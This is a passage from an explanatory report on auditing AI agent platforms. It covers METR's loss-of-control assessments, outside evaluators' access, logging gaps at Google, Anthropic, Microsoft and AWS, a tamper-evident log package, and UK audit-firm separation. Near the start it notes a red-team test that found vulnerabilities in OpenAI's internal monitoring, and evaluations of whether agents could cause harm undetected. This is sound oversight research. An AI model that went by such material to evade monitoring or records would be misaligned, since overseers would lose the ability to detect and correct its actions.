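METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their most advanced agents, has made the most detailed recent attempt to obtain such access. Its October 2026 proposal, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, asks developers to work with it to produce and share evidence on three questions. The first is what internal incidents show about a model's goals, and whether training might have hidden signs of something worse. The second is whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without getting caught. The third is how much AI is speeding up the developer's research.

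The second subject is the closest to an audit of an agent platform because the answer depends on whether the developer's monitoring and records would reveal what an agent did. METR's *Updates* summarise a three-week test in which two employees, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring system.

METR accepts no payment for these assessments. Its funding comes mostly from donations, and it refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it still partly depends on those companies because they give it large amounts of free model access.

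The terms of publication matter as much as money. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But if a company holds a veto and no report appears, a reader can't tell whether the evaluator found nothing or the company blocked the report.

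METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, had better terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold.

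On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The announcement came shortly before both reviews appeared, but too late to change the terms of the first. Six METR employees received company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Working on the company's machines protects its secrets, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends similar arrangements. But the company can also observe auditors who use its machines, so the contract should limit what the company may monitor.

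OpenAI followed on 16 November 2026 by signing agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating concerns.

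None of this is yet auditing in the accountant's sense. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR never meant to claim that it had audited anything. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies make few standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a system might try to escape human control.

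That objection applies much less to ordinary agent records. "A manager approved this €18,400 payment before it went out" is a specific claim, and auditors have long known how to test claims like it. But they usually lack a record that the operator could not have changed.

### The case against a separate body

Outside experts are too expensive and too scarce for a furniture maker to justify having them scrutinise its timber invoices. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, though that money also pays for research. Brundage and colleagues put the number of people who specialise full-time in evaluating the safety of frontier AI at only a few hundred.

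Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated low fees for publishing digests, which suggests that keeping records outside the operator's control costs far less than employing people to interpret them. Cost is therefore a good reason to reserve full audits for serious cases, but it hardly justifies letting the operator hold the only record.

Outsiders also know less about the system. A platform engineer may know that a queue drops entries on busy days, while an auditor who sees only the log may not realise that any are missing. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because it relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Employee-like access should narrow this gap, but people who share an office with the staff they assess may become reluctant to criticise them. It is probably best for internal engineers to investigate first and for outsiders to have the right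 to repeat any part of the work.

A separate body also gives attackers another place to find confidential data. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either case. An audit store that held readable payment records from hundreds of companies would be a far more tempting target. Storing only digests with the separate body, or encrypting the records with the customer's key, reduces the harm from a break-in.

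The most serious objection is capture, in which an auditor comes to share the interests of the company it audits. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

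The point about authority is the strongest, because it would apply to any evaluator that a company admits voluntarily, whatever the evaluator's personal ties. But the conclusion goes too far. METR reported in its November review that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, and Anthropic had no right to veto the review. A company can end such an arrangement, but ending a public one after a critical report would attract attention. That restrains the company, although much less than a legal duty to admit an auditor would.

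A captured auditor can be worse than none if customers stop checking for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. A furniture maker that receives a clean annual report may see no reason to compare the log with its bank statement, even though that comparison would be a better test than the audit.

### Four questions for choosing the separation

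The following test is this reference's own synthesis of the precedents and evidence, not a published standard. It has four questions:

1. Whom must the record convince?
2. Who would gain from altering the record or leaving something out?
3. Does that party control the recorder or the audit store?
4. Does another record of the same fact exist outside that party's control?

Separate access rights and systems are enough if managers use the record only to check their own staff or agents. If someone who doubts the organisation in charge of the recorder has to rely on the record, that organisation should not hold the only evidence. The customer can often keep a second record. A neutral organisation is needed when both sides could gain from a false record, because neither side would trust the other's copy and a court would not trust either.

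That organisation will normally be a separate legal entity, because it has to sign contracts, answer to courts and outlast the companies in the dispute. An existing firm can do this. Founding a new one makes sense mainly when a regulator wants to license the role, as the EU does with trade repositories.

| | Office assistant | Payments agent | Agent whose operator faces a liability claim |
|---|---|---|---|
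| Whom the record must convince | The customer's own managers | The customer's auditor | A court, regulator or insurer |
| Who could gain from a false record | An employee with a mistake to hide | A clerk or manager, or the operator after a platform fault | The operator, and sometimes the customer |
| Does that party control the recorder or store? | No, if staff cannot edit the log | The operator usually does | The operator usually does |
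| Is there another record? | Sent mail and calendar entries | The bank statement, but only for the payment | Often none of what happened inside the platform |
| Separation needed | Access rights and systems | The customer holds a copy and controls approvals | A neutral organisation, legally separate from both sides |

The office assistant arranges meetings and drafts letters for the furniture maker's sales staff. The company has little to gain from changing the assistant's logs, and most mistakes will be visible in someone's inbox, so paying an outside firm to store the logs would be wasteful. The expense would be justified if the company let the assistant send binding offers to customers, because a disputed offer could cost the company money and it might then want to change the logs.

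For the payments agent, the bank statement doesn't show approvals, so the finance manager should sign them with a private key, as Schrock proposes. The furniture maker should also receive its own copy of each record as the recorder writes it. Someone outside accounts payable should hold that copy so that a clerk can't edit it. An outside witness that signs digests of the log would add protection at little cost. The furniture maker doesn't need a specially created audit company unless its payments are large enough that collusion between its managers and the operator is a serious concern.

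In the liability case, suppose the furniture maker claims that a platform fault paid the supplier twice, and wants its money back. Whatever the clerk actually did, the operator would want the records to show two instructions from the clerk, and the furniture maker would want them to show only one. Each has a reason to doubt the other's copy, so a firm that neither controls should receive the records as they are written. If that is too expensive, each side can hold signed digests of the other's records, so that neither can alter those records unnoticed. The digests would not reveal an instruction that the recorder left out from the start.

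*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible or whether the authority behind that authorisation was valid. The audit record for a disputed payment therefore needs to identify the company the agent acted for, as well as the account it used.

Courts are starting to consider what developers of such systems should have done. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Much of the evidence about that monitoring will probably come from OpenAI's own systems.

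## Why vertically integrated platforms struggle to be independent

California may have to rely on OpenAI's records partly because OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and did the monitoring. A vertically integrated platform is an agent platform whose owner also supplies several other layers, such as the model, the hosting, the identity system, the audit store or the evaluation tools. If the furniture maker moves its supplier payments to a platform whose owner supplies every layer except the bank, it will probably have more logs than before, but nobody outside the owner's company will be able to confirm most of them.

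### What disappears at each layer

When different companies supply the layers, each keeps some records for its own purposes, and a customer in a dispute can compare them.

| Layer | What a separate supplier could show | What changes when the operator owns it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own copies of the prompts and replies | The operator holds both copies |
| Runtime | Which tool calls the agent made | The operator writes the first record of every action |
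| Identity system | Whether the finance manager logged in, and which credentials the agent received | The operator can create a login or a credential in the manager's name |
| Gateway | How many requests left the platform | The operator does both counts |
| Hosting | Which machines ran, and when someone deleted a disk | The operator can remove the traces of a deletion |
| Audit store | The records as they first arrived | The operator can edit them later |
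| Evaluation tools | Whether the approval step stops unapproved payments in tests | The operator chooses the tests and decides which results to publish |

Dai and colleagues could check their outside ledger because the model provider had kept its own copy of each call. If the operator also owns the model, a match between the ledger and that copy proves only that the operator's records are consistent with each other.

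Using another company's model may not restore an independent check. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6 among the available models. But according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the beta version of Anthropic's records for coding sessions left out sessions run through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Customers who used Claude that way still had to ask the cloud company for the record, even though it hadn't trained the model.

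The identity system may be the most damaging layer to leave under the operator's control. If the operator's record shows the finance manager approving the timber payment, the furniture maker could use an outside login provider's records to show that the manager was not logged in at the time. An operator that also runs the logins can produce a login record to match the approval.

Evaluation tools can show that an approval step fails one time in fifty, which would make the customer's claim much more believable, even though the tools don't record individual payments. An operator that owns the tools has little reason to look for such a failure and even less to publish it. If the operator buys the company that makes the customer's monitoring tool, the customer can lose this check even if the software doesn't change.

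The tools can also share the agent's weaknesses. Google's semantic governance policies, which entered preview in June 2026, use a language model to judge an agent's proposed tool calls against rules written in plain English. If the agent and the judge both run on Gemini models, they may misread the same instruction. Ghanem and Al-Bander's S grade penalises this kind of overlap.

Even if they have the same owner, several logs are better than one when the suspect is a single engineer. That engineer may be able to edit the runtime's records but not the identity team's.

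### When the second witness belongs to the platform

A gateway or a called service can check the operator only if someone other than the operator runs it. Figuera adds that receipts from called services become more reliable as the number of independent services grows.

That number can be much smaller than the number of services. An office agent might read a document, check a calendar, send an email and save a file, and get a receipt for each. If the platform's owner also runs the email, calendar and storage, all four receipts come from one company. The furniture maker should therefore count the owners of its records rather than the records themselves. For the timber payment, the bank may be the only owner independent of the platform.

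### Google's gateway, and what it records

Google's platform is close to the imaginary one. In July, Mitchell (2026) reported in *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* that the platform's runtime, identity, gateway, registry, evaluation and observability tools were all generally available. Google also makes the Gemini models and runs the data centres.

The layers are closely connected. Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview* explains that the managed runtimes automatically send agents' traffic through the gateway. The gateway looks up the destination in Google's registry, uses the agent's Google identity to decide whether to allow the request, and exports data about the request to Google's observability service. By default, it blocks tools and agents that the customer has not registered. This integration makes the gateway hard for a hijacked agent to avoid, and a customer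 could not easily impose the same restriction on somebody else's runtime.

The gateway's record contains less detail than an auditor would want. Google Cloud's *Monitor traffic through Agent Gateway* lists the record's fields, which include the web request and the decision to allow or deny it. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, the record also includes the tool's name, but the listed fields don't include the tool's arguments. An auditor could learn from this record that the agent called a payment tool at 10:05, but not that it sent €18,400 to a particular account.

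Traces follow a request from one service to the next, so they would help connect the clerk's instruction to the timber payment. But Google recommends tracing only 1% or 0.1% of requests in busy production systems to limit costs, and at those rates the payment would probably not be traced. A customer can instead mark important requests before they reach the gateway and set the gateway to trace all of them.

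Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* states that logs of configuration changes are always on, but Data Access logs are off until the customer enables them. Data Access logs cover the important events for an auditor of agents: calls to the model, new events in an agent's session, and code that the agent runs in a sandbox.

With the default settings, someone with the right permissions could delete the session in which the agent paid the timber supplier, and the audit log would not record the deletion. Deleting one of the agent's stored memories, however, always leaves an entry. The difference probably comes from how Google categorizes operations, and a customer who doesn't read the list closely would be unlikely to notice it.

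Customers can send copies of these logs elsewhere, including to third parties. Google Cloud also lets them lock a log store against changes and supply their own encryption keys, although Google manages the keys by default. Customers who use these options are much better off than those who accept the defaults, but the options only protect entries that Google's software has already written. Only Google can examine the gateway and the runtime closely enough to determine whether an entry is missing.

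### What Anthropic and Microsoft provide

Anthropic supplies the model and, for some products, the machine the agent runs on. According to Anthropic's *Data policies*, web sessions of its coding agent Claude Code run on virtual machines that Anthropic manages, and all outbound traffic passes through a security proxy for audit logging. The proxy is well placed to record what the agent did outside the platform, but the policies give customers no way to obtain its log.

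Customers get their records mainly through the Compliance API, which lets a company's own software download them. Anthropic's *Visibility*, a November 2026 lesson for administrators, distinguishes audit logs, which record who did what and when, from the content of conversations, and the API carries both. But Anthropic captures the activity feed and transcripts of sessions on employees' own machines only while the API is switched on. If the furniture maker switches it on in June, it cannot recover those records for a payment made in March.

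Coverage also depends on the product. This API excludes interactions with the model on Anthropic's developer platform, where companies build their own agents. The beta for coding sessions left out Claude Code on the web, so customers could export transcripts of work done on their own computers, where they might have kept a copy anyway, but not of work done on Anthropic's computers. By November the API did cover cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks.

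One feature, inference hooks, gives an outside party a role. Anthropic sends every prompt from its chat, Cowork and Claude Code to a server run by the customer or its security vendor, and the server allows or refuses the prompt before Claude answers. That server could keep its own log of what employees asked for. The log would record the clerk's instruction to pay the timber invoice, but not whether the money was sent.

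Microsoft automatically turns on auditing for each agent in Agent 365, its system for managing agents. The audit log includes agents' exchanges with people, tools and other agents, which is a broader default than Google's. However, Microsoft's tools for legal searches and retention policies support only exchanges between agents and people. If the furniture maker sued over a duplicate payment, the agent's call to the payment tool should be in the audit log, but the legal search and retention tools would not cover it.

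AWS, Amazon's cloud business, requires more work from the customer. Its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* lists only metrics, such as counts and timings, as the default output for agents, gateways and tools. It tells developers to add code to their agents to get detailed traces. But elsewhere AWS tells customers that the same product captures tool calls and reasoning automatically. A customer could check which description is correct by making a test payment and looking for a record of it.

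The retention periods vary as much as the contents.

| Platform | Records | How long the platform keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Configuration changes | 400 days, which the customer can't change |
| Google Cloud | Model calls and session events, if switched on | 30 days unless the customer chooses another period |
| Anthropic | Chats and files | Until someone deletes them, or for a set period of at least 30 days |
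| Anthropic | Activity feed, if switched on | Six years |
| Microsoft (premium auditing) | Email, files and logins | One year, or up to ten as an option |
| Microsoft (premium auditing) | Other activities | 180 days, or up to ten years as an option |
| OpenAI | Compliance logs for business customers | 30 days |

OpenAI's short retention period matters because its logs are otherwise fairly detailed. According to Elastic, whose software collects them, they include agents' runs, memory access and calls to connected services. OpenAI describes the log files as immutable. Customers that download each file promptly have a copy that OpenAI cannot alter, but if they wait until a year-end audit, the files from the spring will no longer be available. OpenAI also keeps internal audit and security logs, which customers cannot delete through this system.

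Many of the defaults have an ordinary commercial explanation, so a decisive log entry can be missing even when nobody is hiding anything. Detailed logs take up storage that somebody has to pay for. AWS's *Enabling CloudTrail Data Event Logging for Gateway* warns customers that recording gateway requests costs extra and that a busy gateway can produce thousands of entries in a short time. Google explains how to exclude Data Access logs when they push a project over its allotment.

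The owner still has less reason to fix the gaps than an independent supplier would. A company that sells only audit storage loses business if its records prove useless in a dispute, while a company that sells the whole platform could lose a dispute because its own records are used as evidence against it. Better exports also make it easier for customers to move to a competitor. The gaps can go unfixed even without bad faith, because a product team with a limited budget can always find something more urgent to build.

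### Cases in which Microsoft held the records

The best-documented failures come from Microsoft, which may be due as much to its size and the number of people who study its products as to its standards. Some of these failures justify more blame than others.

ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* describes how the US State Department discovered in June 2023 that intruders were reading its email. The department had written its own alert, which used a type of log entry that only customers with Microsoft's premium auditing received. When Microsoft investigated, it found 21 more affected organisations and 503 affected accounts.

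Microsoft had included a decisive record only in its more expensive plans, so customers on cheaper plans could not have run the same alert, even though Microsoft had not lost or hidden anything. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* recounts that, after heavy criticism, Microsoft gave government agencies more logs regardless of their licence and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

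In the 2024 incident, Microsoft permanently lost some of its log data. Late on 2 September, some of the internal programs that upload the data began to malfunction because a fix for one bug in the log collection service had triggered another bug in these programs. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to restart the programs periodically.

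The affected records included logins to Entra, Microsoft's identity system. The loss also affected Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud, three Microsoft products that use those records to help customers detect attacks or check compliance. Because all three relied on the same stream of data, a customer using them had fewer independent safeguards than it might have thought. For the furniture maker, a similar loss could remove the evidence of the finance manager's login from every Microsoft product that might have held a copy.

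The explanation comes from Microsoft's own review, and nothing in the reporting suggests concealment. Microsoft said no security breach was involved. John Sheehan, a vice-president, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had informed all affected customers. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data but had not heard from Microsoft. Missed notices are a plausible result of a large, messy incident, but they would still leave customers who relied on those logs uninformed about the loss.

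Microsoft's conduct is harder to excuse in the case of Copilot, its AI assistant. In July 2025, Zack Korman, the technology chief of a small software company, noticed that Copilot could summarise a file for a user without the audit log showing that it had read the file. He came across this by chance while testing a product that depended on the log. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, which gives Korman's account, says that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had disclosed the problem about a year earlier and that it could occur by accident in normal use.

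Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and fixed it in August 2025. It did not issue a public vulnerability number, on the grounds that customers would receive the fix automatically. In a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. heise online also reported in *AI assistant* that Microsoft had not told the affected customers or the public.

heise's headline has Copilot "falsifying" the logs, which goes too far. The missing entries were a software fault, and there is no evidence that anyone at Microsoft wanted them to be missing. The silence was a decision, however. The fix could not restore entries that Copilot had never written, so a company that later searched its log for everyone who had opened a confidential file could get an incomplete answer with no warning.

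A related fault affected Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, the product failed to log certain administrative actions. These were publishing an agent and changing who could use it, how users logged in, or whether it kept logs. An administrator could therefore have changed an agent's logging without leaving the usual record.

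Microsoft again rated the problem important and had repaired the logging by 5 October. Two of the four event types then became unreliable again and were still unreliable when Datadog published its findings in March 2026. Datadog sells monitoring software, so it benefits from publicity about gaps in a rival's logs, but Microsoft's own rating supports the finding.

Korman and Datadog could detect missing entries because they had performed the actions themselves and knew what the log should contain. Most customers have no list of expected entries to compare with the log.

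These incidents are evidence that one fault can damage every record a single owner keeps, and that the owner may be the only party who knows about the fault. None of them shows an operator altering a record to escape liability. Even a customer that trusts the operator completely needs an outside record because of those two dangers.

### The case for one owner

Integration also solves problems that separate suppliers create. Krishnaprasad's *Building an Enterprise Agent Platform* argues this for Salesforce, which sells business software and an agent platform called Agentforce. Most companies manage logins, data access and connections between programs separately. An agent uses all three in a single task, so a permission that looks safe in one system can be dangerous when combined with a permission in another, and nobody sees all the permissions together.

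Salesforce's answer is to carry the identity of the user and the agent through every step, route all data access through one enforcement layer, and collect the traces in one store. For the timber payment, the clerk's instruction, the purchase order, the approval and the payment request could all carry the same identifiers. Records from four separate companies may lack shared identifiers, and if nobody can match them, they may be less useful than a good record from a company with a stake in the outcome.

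The owner of an integrated platform can also keep a more complete log, because it controls the runtime and the network and can force every request through one gateway, as Google does. An outside recorder receives only what somebody chooses to send it. And an agent that works across five suppliers needs credentials for each, which gives an attacker more to steal and more companies to attack.

Vertically integrated platforms can also repair faults faster. Microsoft corrected Copilot's logging for every customer without asking any of them to install anything. If the recorders had been supplied separately, some customers would still have been running the faulty version a year later. The same arrangement let Microsoft make the fix without telling customers, but they are still better off with the fix than without it.

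These are good arguments for letting one company run the system, but weaker ones for letting it hold the only record. Krishnaprasad describes the design's defining property as its "independence from agent behavior", and gives no measurements. But Salesforce runs the enforcement layer and the store, so the design, like Jing's auditor, is not independent of the operator.

Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* lets customers download traces of their agents' sessions, but it queries Salesforce's own data store to get them. Any trace missing from the store will also be missing from the download.

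Size and reputation give the owner another reason to behave well. If a court found that a large platform had forged a customer's payment records, the platform could lose far more than the value of the invoice. That risk probably deters deliberate forgery, especially over an invoice of €18,400. It deters less in a case worth hundreds of millions, and it does nothing about an entry that a faulty program failed to write.

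### What the existing outside audits cover

Large cloud providers can also point out that outsiders already audit them. Usually, an accounting firm examines a provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and issues a SOC 2 report. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. It also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, if the report is Type 2. Many providers also hold an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which covers how they manage information security.

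SOC 2 audits deserve some weight. An auditor testing the controls over an audit store might check who can log in to it, whether the provider removes departing employees' access, and whether a second person reviews software changes. A customer such as a furniture maker could not do this work itself. The audit also gives the provider a reason to restrict its engineers' access to the logs, since unrestricted access could lead to an embarrassing finding.

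But the auditor gives an opinion on controls, not on any particular customer's records. It tests samples, and the timber payment is very unlikely to be among them. The provider also describes the system to be examined, and it chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement would score 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of who controls the auditor.

In giving the opinion, the auditor normally assumes that customers meet their own responsibilities, such as turning on the logs they need. A customer that never enabled Data Access logs would have no audit record of its agent's model calls, even if Google's controls worked perfectly. The auditor would have no reason to object, because the system worked as described.

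Completeness is the hardest property for such an audit to verify. An auditor can confirm that only authorised staff can edit the Copilot audit log. But to discover that Copilot sometimes read a file without logging it, the auditor would have to use Copilot in many different ways and compare the log with a separate record of what Copilot did. Korman found this gap by accident. A customer can deliberately test for similar gaps by running a few test payments, with their details recorded beforehand, and checking them against the log.

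## Holding records outside an integrated platform

Test payments can reveal a gap in the operator's log on the day of the test, but disputes are usually about other days. For those disputes, the customer needs records, or at least checkpoints, that the operator can't reach. A customer can't make a large platform sell off its gateway or login system, but the customer can negotiate where the records are kept.

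The operator could send each record, as soon as the recorder writes it, to a store that the customer controls or one that another company runs. It could keep the records itself and give outside witnesses only checkpoints. Or it could hand the records to a separately managed audit unit inside its own company.

### One payment, deleted or never recorded

Suppose the furniture maker uses a platform whose owner supplies every layer except the bank. Exported records arrive within seconds, and the operator issues a checkpoint every ten minutes. At 10:05 the agent pays €18,400 without the finance manager's approval. In one case, the recorder writes an accurate record and someone at the operator deletes it at 11:05. In the other, the recorder never records the payment.

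| Arrangement | The operator deletes the record at 11:05 | The recorder never writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Export to the customer | The furniture maker still has its copy, and a comparison shows the deletion | Nothing in the export reveals the payment |
| Third-party store | The store still has its copy, which neither side controls | Nothing in the store reveals the payment |
| Outside witnesses | The log no longer matches the 10:10 checkpoint, but the witnesses can't restore the record | Every checkpoint matches |
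| Internal audit unit | The unit notices if it has its own copy, and the customer finds out if the unit tells it | The unit may find traces elsewhere in the platform, and the customer finds out if the unit tells it |

Whether anyone outside the platform has a trace of the deleted record depends on how soon records are exported or checkpointed. A nightly export or a daily checkpoint would happen after the record was gone.

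Speed makes no difference if nothing was recorded. The furniture maker would find that payment on its bank statement, whichever arrangement it had chosen. But if the agent had instead copied a price list to another program on the platform, the copying wouldn't appear on a bank statement, and only the internal unit would have much chance of finding out.

### What the operator can still do

If the furniture maker keeps the records in its own store, it can retain them for as long as the law allows, and the operator can alter them only before sending them. But in a dispute, the operator could claim, perhaps correctly, that the furniture maker edited its copy. The operator should therefore number and sign each record before it leaves the platform. The furniture maker then can't forge a record, and hiding one would usually leave a gap in the numbers. Gaps also reveal when an export drops entries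 on busy days, but not when the recorder skips the payment and gives its number to the next action.

An export can also stop unnoticed. A signed count of new records, sent every few minutes even when the count is zero, would reveal the interruption because the next count wouldn't arrive. The operator should have to disclose which types of event it doesn't export, how long records take to arrive, and when the export failed. Current terms fall well short of this, since some platforms don't capture certain records until the customer turns on logging for them.

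Storing the records with another company removes the suspicion that the customer edited its copy, but that company could lose the records or refuse to release them during a fee dispute. The operator can still omit records or falsify them before they reach the store. The operator has to disclose who owns the store, pays for it and has administrator rights.

Many services that look like third-party storage depend heavily on the platform. Figuera notes that commercial monitoring products such as Langfuse, LangSmith and Helicone collect traces from inside the agent's process. Another company holds the records, but it receives only what the agent's software sends.

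Witnesses learn the least about the customer's business, but they leave the operator with the most control. Mih proposes that the contract name the witnesses and the longest interval between checkpoints. Because the operator can refuse to open the log, the contract should also require it to produce the full log on request. Older checkpoints then help to locate a change. If the log still matches the 10:00 checkpoint but not the 10:10 one, the operator has altered something from those ten minutes.

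An internal unit can read the recorder's code, compare the log with network traffic and make test payments on the live system, but the operator's management can keep the unit's findings from customers or cut its budget. Customers would need to know who appoints and dismisses the head of the unit, what the unit examined, and what management removed from its reports.

A signed export is the best starting point for the furniture maker because it preserves the content of the record and doesn't require a new company. The internal unit could then investigate any mismatch between the export and the bank statement, and would find it harder to ignore a discrepancy that the customer can already prove.

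### halo-record, a log that the vendor runs and the customer checks

Brian Kuan's open-source package halo-record is a small working example of a log with outside witnesses. A company that sells an agent adds the package to the agent's software. According to its PyPI page, one line of code is enough to start recording tool calls, and the package can also record model calls, access to data and approvals. It links the records in a hash chain and produces a report that each customer can check. It also tags each record with its source, such as the agent itself or a gateway's existing log. A witness receives only the number of records and the latest digest.

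The package includes a demonstration in which the user deletes a line from a log and the report flags the change. This deletion is easy to detect because the user doesn't recalculate the later digests. On the programmers' forum Hacker News, readers asked why a vendor couldn't edit the log and rebuild the chain. Kuan, who posts as brian_kuan in *Show HN*, agreed that the protection depends on publishing checkpoints on a schedule, and added that the customer would be able to see a missed checkpoint.

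Kuan is less careful on the project's page, which describes the log as one "the vendor runs but cannot edit". The page also says that a chain held only by the vendor proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, but the vendor could do both and rebuild the chain.

The page acknowledges that such a vendor could delete a bad day's records and reseal the chain, or never write a record at all, and it presents a witness as the remedy. A witness would expose the deletion if it already had a checkpoint covering that day, but it would not reveal that a record was never written.

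The recorder also runs inside the agent's own process. Kuan chose this because a gateway can't detect when the agent's own code reads a database or writes a file. But the vendor could alter the recorder, or call the payment tool from code that the recorder doesn't cover. Customers can read the published program, which has about 5,300 lines (Zorz, 2026, *Halo-record*), but they can't tell whether the vendor is running it unmodified. A critic on Hacker News also pointed out that even a perfect record of the agent's work doesn't show whether the vendor used the customer's data for anything else.

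Adoption is still early. Kuan told Zorz that most users are engineers and security researchers trying out the package, and that vendors volunteer "because it closes deals". Kuan plans to fund the project by running a paid witness service. Another forum reader saw the lack of a well-known witness as the main difficulty, and Kuan agreed it was a gap.

The furniture maker doesn't need to wait for a recognised outside witness. Anyone can run the witness software, so the company could collect the count and the digest itself every ten minutes and check the log against them. An outside witness becomes important when the evidence has to convince a court or an insurer.

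### The British test of separation inside a firm

Accounting has tried the internal unit on a large scale. The UK practices of Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC audit companies, but earn much more from other work, such as tax advice and consulting. In 2019 the competition authority worried that this income weakened the auditors' focus, and recommended a strong split inside each firm. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC, 2020), which regulates auditors, then set out principles for this "operational separation", which the four firms adopted voluntarily. Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) criticised the regulator for not breaking up the firms.

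The current version, the FRC's *Operational Separation* (2024), contains 21 principles. The most relevant to an agent platform are these:

- An Audit Board oversees the audit practice. Its chair and most of its members are independent of the firm and of the companies the firm audits.
- A committee made up only of these outsiders oversees the pay and promotion of audit partners. Pay should primarily reward good work, and never sales for other departments.
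- The audit practice deals with the rest of the firm at market prices and produces its own profit and loss account.
- Audit work brings in at least 75% of the practice's revenue.
- A senior manager attests to the regulator each year that the firm complies.

The firm's leaders keep a good deal of power. The senior partner must consult the Audit Board before appointing the head of audit, and the board may object or later seek that person's removal. But under the principles, the board can't appoint or remove the head of audit itself.

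All four firms met the 2024 deadline, according to the FRC's *Big Four audit firms conclude transition period of operational separation* (2024). The regulator considered them "broadly compliant" for financial years ending in 2024 and "materially compliant" for those ending in 2025. In reaching the later judgement, it fully assessed two firms and accepted the other two firms' own attestations, according to the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026).

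Audit quality improved over the same period, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the separation. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2025* (2025) reports that the share of inspected audits at the six largest firms needing no more than limited improvements rose from 70% in 2020/21 to 86% in 2024/25. Two of those firms were outside the scheme. One of them, Forvis Mazars, went from 44% to 90% in a single year, although the later figure comes from only ten audits. In 2026 the FRC still reported findings on ethics and independence at EY and PwC, so the new boards had not eliminated such problems.

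The Centre for Public Interest Audit, a UK policy body, interviewed the firms and the outsiders on their boards. Its *What is Operational Separation?* (2026) calls the policy a success, but accepts that the policy's effect on quality is hard to separate from the effects of new standards, heavier investment and changes in supervision. Some of the outsiders warned against overstating their own influence, and their warning is more credible because the people interviewed had an interest in a favourable verdict. The firms also reported significant costs, including that of recruiting the outsiders.

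No law would enforce the separation if the arrangement failed. The government had planned legislation to let a new regulator design the separation and, if necessary, enforce a full split, but abandoned it in January 2026.

An agent platform's audit unit would have a harder job than these practices, which audit other companies and are separated to protect them from the attraction of consulting income. The unit would examine its own employer, which might owe the furniture maker money because of what the unit found. It would also have no client fees, so the 75% rule would be useless, and its budget would depend on the people it investigated.

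The rules on outside board members, pay and published accounts would still help. A unit with such a board would fall between grades 1 and 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale for who controls the auditor. The British results don't justify treating such a unit as a replacement for a copy of the records held outside the company.

### Keeping personal data and secrets out of the copies

An outside copy exposes whatever the record contains. For the timber payment, that could include the clerk's name, the supplier's bank account and the price of the timber. The operator may also regard its prompts and fraud checks as trade secrets, and can reasonably leave them out of an export as long as the record still shows what the agent did, who authorized it and which checks it passed.

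An outside store can keep records that it can't read if the operator encrypts each one with the customer's public key before sending it, much as services do with receipts in Sello. The auditor then needs the customer's cooperation to read the records, and the customer must not lose its private key. Figuera acknowledges that losing the key would make all past receipts unreadable, and the first version of Sello doesn't provide for a spare. Having a law firm hold a spare key would solve that problem, but it would also let the firm read every record.

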